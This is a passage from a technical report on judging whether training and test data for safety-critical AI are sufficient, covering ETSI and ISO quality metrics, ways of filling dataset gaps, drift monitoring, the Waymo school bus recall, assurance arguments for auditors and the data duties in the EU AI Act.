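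ETSI's catalogue is smaller but more specific, with a definition, a measurement method and a worked example for each of its 18 metrics. They cover missing values, accuracy, timeliness, labels, bias and privacy. Some of them overlap. Redundancy and uniqueness are calculated from the same count of duplicate records, and lineage and traceability are nearly identical, so good scores on all 18 metrics are not 18 separate pieces of evidence. None of the metrics measures whether the training and test data are independent.

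The names of two ETSI metrics can mislead. The "integrity" score averages completeness, accuracy and consistency. Replacing valid values with other valid values would leave the score unchanged, so it does not test for tampering. The "representation bias" metric compares how often each group has a favourable outcome. In the census data, about 11 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men earned more than $50,000, a ratio of 0.36. That may be an accurate record of unequal pay. Women also make up only a third of the records, a problem of representativeness that the metric does not show.

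Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm rate how well the publications about a dataset document nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data have become out of date), traceability and verifiability. For four well-known driving datasets recorded on real roads, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. They found no evidence of independence for three of the four, including nuScenes, the dataset with the overlapping roads.

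These ratings measure documentation, so a blank does not prove that the data are faulty. But an auditor usually starts from the documentation, which omits independence more often than any other property.

A planned European standard, prEN 18284, may eventually bring some of these definitions together. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the standard as including metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

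### What needs a person, and where thresholds come from

Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that the group behind ETSI's catalogue built an open-source tool that scores any dataset against all 18 metrics. A program can do the arithmetic, but ETSI itself concludes that many metrics need information from outside the dataset, such as true values, physical limits or system logs. The checks in this section divide roughly as follows:

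| Check | What a tool can do | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Compute agreement and overlap; flag suspicious labels | The right answer, and whether an image is ambiguous |
| Duplicates | Find identical files and similar images | Whether two similar records describe the same case |
| Independence | Find shared identifiers and nearby locations | Which links between examples matter for the task |
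| Missing records | Count blanks and gaps in numbering | Why they are missing, and who was never recorded |
| Provenance | Count incomplete histories | Whether the recorded history is true |
| Tampering | Detect files that changed after arrival | Whether to trust the source in the first place |

ETSI's trials show what can happen when the outside information is missing. To measure accuracy in the engine data, ETSI checked whether 192 readings lay within three standard deviations of their own average. A sensor that always read five degrees too high would pass, because its average would also be five degrees too high. To measure label quality in the census data, ETSI took the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 and confirmed that their income label was also above $50,000. The score was 100 per cent, but the check covered fewer than one record in 200.

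Neither ETSI nor Abbaspour and colleagues derive a threshold from accidents or from a model's error rate. ETSI's threshold of 0.9 for box overlap comes from an example, and its limit of 0.8 for the ratio between groups is a convention for detecting discrimination. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate their method with requirements for at least 2,200 frames in one test set and at least 10,000 fully labelled images for another task, but calculate neither number from a safety target. They report that, in practice, people judge driving datasets by comparing models' scores with earlier results, while limits for simulated scenarios and for monitoring depend on the project.

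Another of their example requirements could even reduce safety. It requires annotated pedestrians to be no more than 70 per cent hidden, so one person 70.1 per cent hidden makes the dataset fail. Few labellers could measure occlusion that precisely. A child stepping out from behind a parked van may be 80 per cent hidden, and the experimental detector in an earlier section missed 62 per cent of the smallest pedestrians who were more than three-quarters hidden. A dataset that excludes such people would not show one of the detector's worst weaknesses.

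A developer can derive at least one threshold from a safety target. If labellers overlook a share u of pedestrians, the detector might miss all of those pedestrians too, so its true miss rate could be as high as u plus the miss rate measured on labelled pedestrians. To claim a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the developer could allow 0.05 per cent for each part. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 0.05 per cent of labelled pedestrians takes 5,990 encounters without a miss. To show the same for the labellers, the team needs another 5,990 pedestrians whose presence it knows from some other source, such as staged crossings, and the labellers must overlook none of them.

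## Filling gaps before and after release

By this stage a developer usually has a list of gaps, such as conditions with too few cases, groups for which the model errs too often, and labels that need redoing. Closing a gap takes the same six steps before release and after it:

1. Find the gap and work out its cause.
2. Choose a remedy.
3. Add the data, with different people and places in the training and test sets.
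4. Retrain the model.
5. Retest every subgroup, including those that the new data do not concern.
6. Record the new version, what changed, why, and the test results.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar loop in industry, called the data flywheel. Developers flag wrong predictions or labels in a released product, send them for relabelling, retrain the model on the corrected data and release it again. Abbaspour and colleagues expect each cycle to improve the model and the data, but this depends on somebody noticing the errors, and on step 5, because retraining can also break things that worked.

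### Bosch's method for finding gaps

New data help only if missing data caused the errors. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, a 2025 proposal by Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues from Bosch and the University of Kassel, therefore starts by separating the possible causes. The network may be badly designed for the task, the recordings may be too noisy to show the right answer, or the data may lack something. If the recordings are too noisy, more of the same kind won't help.

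To find out what is missing, they split the probability of an example into three factors. With o for the conditions, y for the correct answer and x for the image,

p(x, y, o) = p(o) × p(y | o) × p(x | y, o)

The factor p(o) is the share of the data recorded in those conditions. For rain at night, it is zero in the million sunny images. p(y | o) is the share of each answer among the data from those conditions, and it would be lopsided for the supplier whose night images nearly all contained a pedestrian. p(x | y, o) describes how much the images vary once the conditions and the answer are fixed, and it would be narrow for a data set with only twenty volunteers. Counting combinations of conditions, as in an earlier section, checks only p(o).

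Moustafa and colleagues accept a model in conditions o if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is the model's performance, τ is the required level and α is the tolerated chance of being wrong. Suppose the pedestrian detector must find at least 95 per cent of pedestrians, and the developer wants to be 95 per cent sure that it does. Before testing, the developer treats every detection rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 20 encounters without a miss, the probability that the rate is at least 95 per cent is 1 − 0.95^21, or 0.66, so the detector fails the criterion. Moustafa and colleagues call this a data gap, because there are too few cases for a reliable estimate. Another 40 encounters without a miss would raise the probability to 0.96. If the detector had missed 30 of 200 encounters, the probability would be close to zero, and they would call that a confirmed performance gap. More test data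 would settle the first case, but the second needs a better model.

In the first stage of their loop, Moustafa and colleagues generate artificial test images for combinations of conditions, using larger combinations only where safety depends on them. In the second, they generate training images for the conditions in which the model failed, retrain it, test it again and revise the requirements if necessary. To choose the training images, they would combine the requirements with active learning, in which developers pick the examples that leave the model most uncertain. Active learning alone does not account for danger, and it can miss cases where the model is confident but wrong, such as when it classifies an occupied street as empty.

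Their claim that small errors in rare groups can significantly raise the overall risk is doubtful. A rare group adds little to the total under their own formula, so errors in that group can go unnoticed in the total.

More seriously, Moustafa and colleagues report no experiments, although they write that the approach sets a new state of the art. They would also use the same image generator for the tests and the training data. A model could learn how that generator renders rain, pass the next generated tests and still fail in real rain. Anyone who tries the method should reserve a set of real images for the final test.

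### What each remedy can supply

| Remedy | Can supply | Cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection | Real cases of a named condition, from the production camera | Events too dangerous to stage; conditions nobody has named |
| Searching recordings | Real rare cases in their natural surroundings | Conditions the cameras never met |
| Augmentation (altering existing images) | Known changes in appearance, such as blur | New people, places or behaviour |
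| Simulated or generated images | Rare and dangerous scenes in any number | Details that the simulator or generator leaves out |
| Pre-trained model | Features learned from far more images than one developer could collect | A record of the conditions those images covered |
| Narrower operational design domain (ODD) | Quick protection without new data | Service in the excluded conditions |

Targeted collection provides the best evidence but costs the most, so each trip is worth planning. Abbaspour and colleagues treat planning as a sequence of decisions in which the team tries to cover as many joint requirements as possible in the fewest kilometres. For example, a team can fill several gaps in one wet evening on an unlit street with volunteers who walk, run and use wheelchairs.

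Companies with large fleets can search the driving data they already have. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and Waymo uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million driverless miles. Suppose 100 of 10 million recorded scenes show a wheelchair user on an unlit street. If a search program finds 80 of them, along with 720 false matches, people have 800 scenes to review. The 20 scenes it misses may well be the darkest, where the detector is also least reliable. The team can find some of those through other signals, such as sudden braking or a disagreement between camera and radar.

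Augmentation takes little effort, but a daytime photograph darkened by a program lacks the headlight glare and road reflections of a real night scene. Augmentation can also fix one problem and worsen another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that training on images with random noise made networks better at handling noise but often worse with changes in contrast. A team that adds noise to its training images should therefore retest its model on foggy images, because fog lowers contrast.

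### Simulated and generated cases

Simulated data can improve results on real inputs. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, Moroianu and colleagues (2025) generated more than 565,000 chest X-rays with a chosen mix of sexes, ages and ethnic groups. They tested the resulting disease classifiers on over 137,000 real X-rays from five institutions. Mixing the generated and real images in training raised accuracy by 2.7 per cent. Training on the generated images first and the real ones afterwards raised it by 6.5 per cent and also narrowed the gap between groups in missed diagnoses, probably because the later training on real images can correct errors the network learned from the generated ones.

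In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms and a humanoid on both simulated and real demonstrations. Adding the simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38 per cent, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real scene.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of combining simulated and real demonstrations in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing from Pixels*. They ran more than 800 real-world trials in which a robot used camera images to push an object into position. Simulated demonstrations helped most when real ones were scarce. Adding more of them improved performance up to a plateau, which only more real demonstrations could raise. For this task, errors in the simulated physics seemed to matter more than unrealistic images, so a team that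 improves only the graphics may leave the larger problem unfixed.

Simulated inputs that differ from real ones can undo the gain by creating a shortcut, as the supplier's busy crossings did. If the developer adds 10,000 generated images of rain at night, all with pedestrians, the network can learn that the generator's smooth, regular raindrops mean a pedestrian. Real raindrops don't look like that, so what the network learned is useless on the street. The developer can fix this in the same way, by also generating empty wet streets and some dry daytime scenes.

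Wei and colleagues found that their best robots could tell simulation from reality, and that some visual difference between the two even helped, so this ability is not in itself the problem. A robot may need it if the right way to push differs between simulation and reality.

Labels can also differ between simulated and real images. A simulator records where every pedestrian is, so it may draw a box around one with only three visible pixels, whereas a person labelling a real image would leave that pedestrian out. The network then trains on contradictory labels for hidden people. The team can avoid this by applying the same occlusion rules to both kinds of image.

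None of these experiments tested safety at the low failure rates discussed earlier. Simulated failures help teams find weaknesses, but a team calculating a failure rate cannot substitute a thousand simulated passes for a thousand real encounters unless it has shown that the two give similar results.

### Pre-trained models

A pre-trained model lets a small team benefit from images of places and weather that the team has never recorded. The team only has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for the task at hand.

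Fine-tuning can also reduce that benefit. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that, across ten data sets, adjusting all of a model's weights gave 2 percentage points more accuracy on familiar data than adjusting only the last layer, but 7 points less on unfamiliar data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would choose the less robust model. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models can help. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues report that this gave 4 to 6 points more accuracy than earlier methods on changed versions of ImageNet, with no loss on the usual version.

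It is less certain that variety in the original data produces the gain. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pre-trained one network on a quarter of ImageNet's classes, with four times as many images of each. After fine-tuning, it was as robust as a network pre-trained on all the classes. The quantity of data mattered most in their experiments. Shi and colleagues found a clear benefit from varied tasks in robot pre-training, so the effect of variety may depend on the field and on what varies.

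Developers who build on a pretrained model often cannot find out what its training data contained. OpenAI has never released the images used to train CLIP, for example, so a developer who builds a pedestrian detector on it cannot count how many of them showed wheelchair users in the rain, or check whether someone manipulated them. The training data may also include public test images, so a good score on a public benchmark could partly reflect memorization.

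A developer can still measure whether the pre-trained model helps. The test images should be private and recorded after the model's training ended, so that they cannot have been in its training data. If the detector finds wheelchair users in the rain in these images, the developer has evidence for that condition, whatever the original data contained. But the developer cannot count the hidden data as coverage of any condition the tests leave out.

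### Narrowing the domain

Sometimes the quickest remedy is to stop using the system where it fails. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted by Waymo and published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and drove on.

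Waymo restricted its service the same day, excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooded fast roads. To do this, it applied weather-related controls and map changes to all 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The car detected the water but responded wrongly by driving on, so more pictures of floods might not have changed the outcome. Narrowing the conditions in which the car could operate worked quickly because nobody had to know exactly why it drove on. But this approach requires a reliable way to tell where the excluded condition will occur, and a weather forecast would not show flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

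### How conditions change after release

Drift can affect the inputs, the frequency of each answer, or the link between them. In the notation used for Bosch's method:

- p(x) changes when new kinds of input appear, such as electric scooters or a new scanner.
- p(y) changes when an answer becomes more or less common, such as pneumonia in winter.
- p(y | x) changes when the same input needs a different answer, for example because a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis.

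*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43 per cent during the first wave of COVID-19, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The remaining patients were probably sicker, so the increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate. But nurses still had to answer the alerts, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

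### Monitors and their errors

A rain gauge or a map can reliably show that a car has left its ODD, but only for conditions that someone has listed. For other conditions, developers use novelty detectors, the alarms for unfamiliar inputs described earlier. The German white paper *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a robust system as one that, among other things, responds suitably to unknown inputs.

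Novelty detectors make many errors when new inputs resemble the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared dozens of methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The simplest treats an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest probability is low. For a network trained on ImageNet, its AUC was about 0.85 for images quite unlike the training data and about 0.76 for new kinds of object that resembled known ones. An AUC of 0.76 means that it rated a similar new object as more familiar than a known one about a quarter of the time. Most other methods did only slightly better on the similar objects.

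Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms if new inputs are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 lies outside the ODD, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those scenes but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million scenes it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. A car cannot stop for every alarm, but it could slow down slightly or send the recordings to people who look for patterns, so that false alarms cause less disruption.

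A model can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make an error on a familiar one. For example, a detector may find a pedestrian in an unusual costume but miss an ordinary one in a dark coat. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should therefore judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches. They show that the best monitor for spotting new kinds of input is not always the best for spotting errors.

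Finding errors requires correct answers, which arrive late or cost money. If people check a sample of encounters each week, the sample size determines what changes they can notice. Suppose the detector's miss rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. In a sample of 100 encounters, the expected number of misses rises from one to two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a sample of 1,000, it rises from 10 to 20, and a detector with a 1 per cent miss rate would produce 20 or more misses in fewer than one week in a hundred.

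### When to retrain, and what can go wrong

The team should decide in advance what will restart the loop. Sensible triggers include a miss rate above a set limit in any subgroup, a change in the mix of inputs, a planned move to a new city, and a single serious event. The limits need some slack. If the team checks all 720 combinations every week and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it can expect about seven false alarms a week.

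Retraining on a fixed schedule avoids this question, but each new version can do worse than the last on some inputs. A network uses the same weights for many kinds of input, so changing them to fit data from wet nights can alter its outputs on dry days. Adding data also changes the proportions in the training set, and every training run involves some randomness.

Suppose the old detector missed 300 of 10,000 test encounters and the new one misses 250. The new version may have fixed 150 of the old misses and introduced 100 new ones. Suppose also that 50 of the new misses are among 400 encounters with people who are crouching or seated. The old version missed 12 of those 400, and the new one still misses all 12. The miss rate for those people rises from 3 to 15.5 per cent, even though the overall miss rate falls from 3 to 2.5 per cent.

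In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call such new errors negative flips. They reduce these flips by penalising the new model during training when its answers move away from the old model's, especially on examples the old model got right. This can also preserve the old model's shortcuts, so the team still needs to retest. It should run both versions on the same cases and look at each flip, because two overall scores would show only the difference of 50 misses.

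### Whether good records make upkeep cheaper

Suppose a city introduces delivery robots, and the developer wants to know whether the training data contain any. If every image has a list of the objects in it, one query can answer this. If not, someone has to look through a million images, which would take about 1,400 hours at five seconds each. A program could narrow the search, but people would still have to check its results. Good records also keep the team from collecting more data on conditions it has already covered, and show which tests a change affects.

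The evidence that documenting data coverage saves money overall is thin, and comes from argument and practical experience. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued from experience at Google that dependencies on data are costly because they build up easily and few tools can trace them. Fink and colleagues build data sheets and records of decisions into the normal development process and describe their use at BITMARCK, a German IT company. A proper test would compare the cost of updates in similar projects with and without documented coverage, including the cost of keeping the records. If a developer never updates a model, the records could easily cost more than they save.

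### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States normally need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages frequent retraining. Since December 2022, US law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in a device's application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application.

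The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalized in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them that covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

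A maker of software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to support machines from two more manufacturers. Its protocol could specify how many X-rays it will collect from each machine and how it will keep test patients out of the training data. The protocol could also allow the update's release only if the share of collapsed lungs the software finds does not fall in any age group. The agreed test would then also protect patients X-rayed on machines the software already supports.

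The method suits gaps that the maker can foresee. If the FDA has authorised the software only for adults, a plan for new machines does not let the maker extend the software to children. A maker could not have foreseen COVID-19, although a plan to retrain when the mix of patients changes might have covered part of the response. The guidance doesn't set general figures for how much data to add or how far performance may fall, so the maker has to propose limits for the FDA to judge.

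### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop for school buses that were letting children on or off with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, as US states require. The official documents give an explanation other than a gap in the data, though a gap seems possible because Waymo later worked with a school district to collect examples of bus lights.

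Waymo writes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on too early. Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In some encounters the software wrongly classified the car as being in the way, so the car moved on. These features had not caused this behaviour until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do.

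Waymo did not mention training data in the report and left the field for the cause empty. The prediction method may well rely on a learned model, and new training data may have been part of the change, but the report confirms neither. It does document an update that broke existing behaviour. A test set of encounters with stopped school buses, run on every release, might have revealed the problem before Waymo deployed the update.

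Waymo identified the behaviour in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Under the new software, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November.

The Austin school district counted more violations, with its bus cameras recording 19 between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The release reached most cars only in mid-September, so some of the 19 may have had another cause. In a letter in NHTSA's file, the district put the average at 1.5 violations a week and complained that five had occurred after Waymo's 5 November letter about the updates. Waymo was installing the new software until 17 November, so those five alone do not show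 that the fix had failed.

Later events are harder to explain that way. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one of the new cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, in clear daylight, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

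Waymo told The Independent that it had met the district about "a collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". More varied examples of bus lights could help a car that is unsure whether the signals are active, as the one on 12 January apparently was. They would help less with the fault described in the recall report, because those cars had already recognised that they should stop. Even in the January case, a correct answer from the assistant would probably have kept the car in place. Waymo evidently thought more examples might be useful, but that is weak evidence that a lack of them caused the violations.

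If the fix had changed nothing and violations had continued at the district's average of 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without any would have been roughly e^(−3), or 5 per cent. The district recorded five more in about nine weeks that included school holidays, so the rate probably fell but did not reach zero. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March, which is a good sign, although the number of citations also depends on who is watching the buses. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to determine what caused the later incidents, and until the cause is known, it is not possible to say whether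 missing data played a part.

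## Showing an auditor that the data are sufficient

Waymo left the cause of the school bus fault blank in its recall report, but a developer who wants an auditor's approval must explain its data. The auditor did not see the team choose the conditions, film the streets or correct the labels, so the records must be detailed enough for an outsider to follow each decision and repeat each measurement.

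### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability. Auditability is the capacity for independent assessment, transparency concerns what information is available, and explainability concerns whether people can understand a model's decisions. If a team published all its images without recording why it collected them, nobody could judge whether they were sufficient. An auditor can, however, check the data behind a network even if nobody understands its inner workings.

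Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector has now collected the data on heavy rain at night that an earlier section required. An auditor should be able to find six things (the entries are illustrative):

| What the auditor needs | Entry for heavy rain at night |
|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 299 separate encounters for each of the 24 combinations of posture, clothing and street lighting |
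| Reason | The car might fail to brake for someone crossing; 299 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below 1 per cent |
| Data version | Test set 3.2, with the hash of its file list |
| Measurement | Detector 5.1 missed nobody in 7,176 encounters; date, test program and settings attached |
| Known gaps | No children; volunteers from two cities only |
| Acceptance | The head of safety accepted both gaps on a stated date, for a first release limited to 30 km/h in heavy rain at night |

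Few people like putting their name to a weakness, but without the last two entries an auditor cannot tell whether anyone considered the risk.

The auditor may work for the company or come from outside. Verma and colleagues write that internal audits help developers improve a system, but that outsiders do not regard them as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### An assurance argument for one hazard

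The six entries are facts, and someone still has to explain why they add up to safety. An assurance argument does this by linking a safety claim to the evidence for it and stating the assumptions. AMLAS, the method from York, provides templates for such arguments. A short one for the pedestrian detector might claim that, in heavy rain at night, the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of people crossing 25 to 60 metres ahead. It could run as follows:

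1. The requirement fits the hazard, because the safety expert derived the distances from the car's speed and brakes.
2. The data meet the requirement. A table shows 299 encounters in each of the 24 combinations, at least a third of them with oncoming headlights, all from the production camera.
3. The labels are complete. The crew staged every crossing, so it knows how many people crossed, and the labellers found them all.
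4. The test is new to the model, because the developer reserved 60 volunteers and 40 streets for it before filming began.
5. The detector missed nobody in the 7,176 encounters.

The developer should write the assumptions beside the steps. This argument assumes that the encounters are independent and that staged crossings resemble real ones.

### Where an auditor would attack it

Sixty volunteers made about five crossings each in every combination. If the detector has trouble with one volunteer's raincoat, it will probably have trouble all five times. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same volunteer, the effective sample size for a combination is

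299 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100

and the claim weakens from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective size is 249 and the claim weakens only to 1.2 per cent. The auditor would therefore ask for the errors of earlier versions, which can show how strongly misses cluster. The developer could then either settle for the weaker claim or recruit more volunteers and film each of them less.

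The auditor would also ask how many versions of the detector the team had tried on this test set. A version that misses 1 per cent of people in one combination has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 encounters by luck. If the team tests ten such versions whose misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. Step 5 is therefore convincing only with a log of every run, including the failures.

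The auditor should also compare the time stamps with records from a weather station. At two minutes per crossing, 7,176 crossings take 239 hours of filming. The team defined heavy rain as at least 4 mm an hour, and many cities probably have only a few dozen such hours at night each year, though several crews working at once could film enough crossings. If the team used sprinklers instead, step 2 needs evidence that the detector performs equally well in artificial and real rain.

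Other objections concern people missing from the test. The volunteers knew that a car was coming, so they may have moved more steadily than someone running for a bus. For safety, no children took part, and a child is smaller in the image than an adult at the same distance. The experimental detector that Gauerhof and colleagues tested missed small figures much more often than larger ones. The developer could use child-sized dummies, but would have to show that the detector responds to them as it does to children.

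Finally, a miss rate of 1 per cent may be far too high. If a fleet meets 10,000 people a year in these conditions, the claim allows up to 100 misses. The argument is acceptable only with evidence that the radar detects nearly all the people the camera misses.

### Datasheets, lineage and version control

To answer such questions, a team needs records from the whole life of the data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard form that creators fill in for each data set. The form covers why they made the data set, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it. A datasheet is a good place to state, for example, that every volunteer came from one of two cities.

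Lineage connects a test result to the recordings behind it, so an auditor can trace the figure of 7,176 encounters back to the provenance record of each one.

Version control keeps each release of the data set unchanged under its own number, so that people can compare releases. Suppose version 3.2 leaves out 40 encounters that were in version 3.1, with the note "blurred". If those 40 include every encounter the detector missed in its previous test, removing them turned a failed test into a pass. The images may be too blurred to use, but the auditor can check this only if version 3.1 still exists.

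Sometimes a team has to delete data for legal reasons, for example when a volunteer withdraws consent. Nobody can then reproduce the original test exactly. The team should record the deletion and repeat the test on the remaining data, where some combinations may now fall below 299.

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards, short descriptions that accompany data sets on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded data sets, 86 per cent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. But even the popular data sets' cards devoted only about 2 per cent of their text to considerations for using the data, the section where warnings about gaps belong.

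A completed field can also be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text data sets and reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time and had error rates above 50 per cent. Licences are easier to verify than claims about coverage, so auditors have good reason to check samples of the other fields.

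People seem to use datasheets when they have them. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic data set and asked them to think aloud while they worked. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The study was small and concerned ethical problems, so it is only indirect evidence that a datasheet would help someone notice that rain is missing from the data.

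### How far auditors can get today

In their 2022 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues proposed a "certification readiness matrix" to track which parts of an AI system auditors can examine. Its rows are the phases of the system's life, plus its organisational and physical setting. Its columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell has a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability).

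Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest, because auditors can largely adapt existing methods to them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and Berghoff and colleagues did not expect breakthroughs soon.

They warned that the scores were rough estimates based on their own experience and intuition and should not be overrated, and that they had not yet worked out the scoring rules. The matrix is also optimistic because they scored the applications described in ten workshop talks and kept only the highest score for each cell. If one project scored 8 for traceability and 2 for robustness, and another scored 3 and 6, the matrix would show 8 and 6, although neither project reached both.

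Traceability may be possible but rare in practice. In a review of earlier research, Verma and colleagues write that developers often see documenting their data as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary, since they work on several projects at once in a fast-moving industry. They also describe a lack of standard tools and measures. Better research could eventually make robustness easier to audit, but developers can improve their record-keeping without it if they have time and someone insists on it.

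### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union now legally requires some of these records. Article 10 of its AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. For that purpose, the data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". This wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, which includes this summer's changes.

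The article requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not define the term or give a test for it. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as the purpose requires. A million images from one sunny city would clearly fail for a system meant for all of Europe, but it is much less clear whether 2 per cent of images from unlit streets would be enough if 10 per cent of encounters happen there. Data sets can meet the criteria in combination, which allows the separate representative and hazard-based test sets recommended earlier.

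"To the best extent possible" softens the duty to have error-free and complete data, but does not seem to apply to relevance or representativeness. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, lacked the phrase and set a standard that no large data set could have met. A provider that claims to have done its best should be able to show how many labels were wrong in a sample, what it did about them and why it stopped there. "Complete" could mean that the data cover every condition or that no values are missing, so a careful provider would show both.

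The other duties in Article 10 are closer to the auditor's six items. Providers must document where the data came from, how they prepared the data and what they assume the data measure. They must also assess how much data they need, identify any gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. Under Article 9, they must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The law therefore requires numbers but lets the provider choose them. Since the provider must set them before the test, an auditor should ask for proof of when they were set.

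Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market, and Annex IV calls for it to include datasheets on the training data where relevant. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after that date, by which time the people who wrote it may have left.

### Who has to comply, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

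Article 10 will not apply directly to the pedestrian detector on either date. Cars and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, so they are governed mostly by their own sector laws, which are to include corresponding requirements "in due course". The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. Medical devices remain in Section A, where Article 10 applies directly, although the Commission can limit specific duties where sector law already gives equivalent protection and must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

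A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) A provider whose old data have gaps therefore has an unfortunate incentive to leave the system as it is to avoid Article 10.

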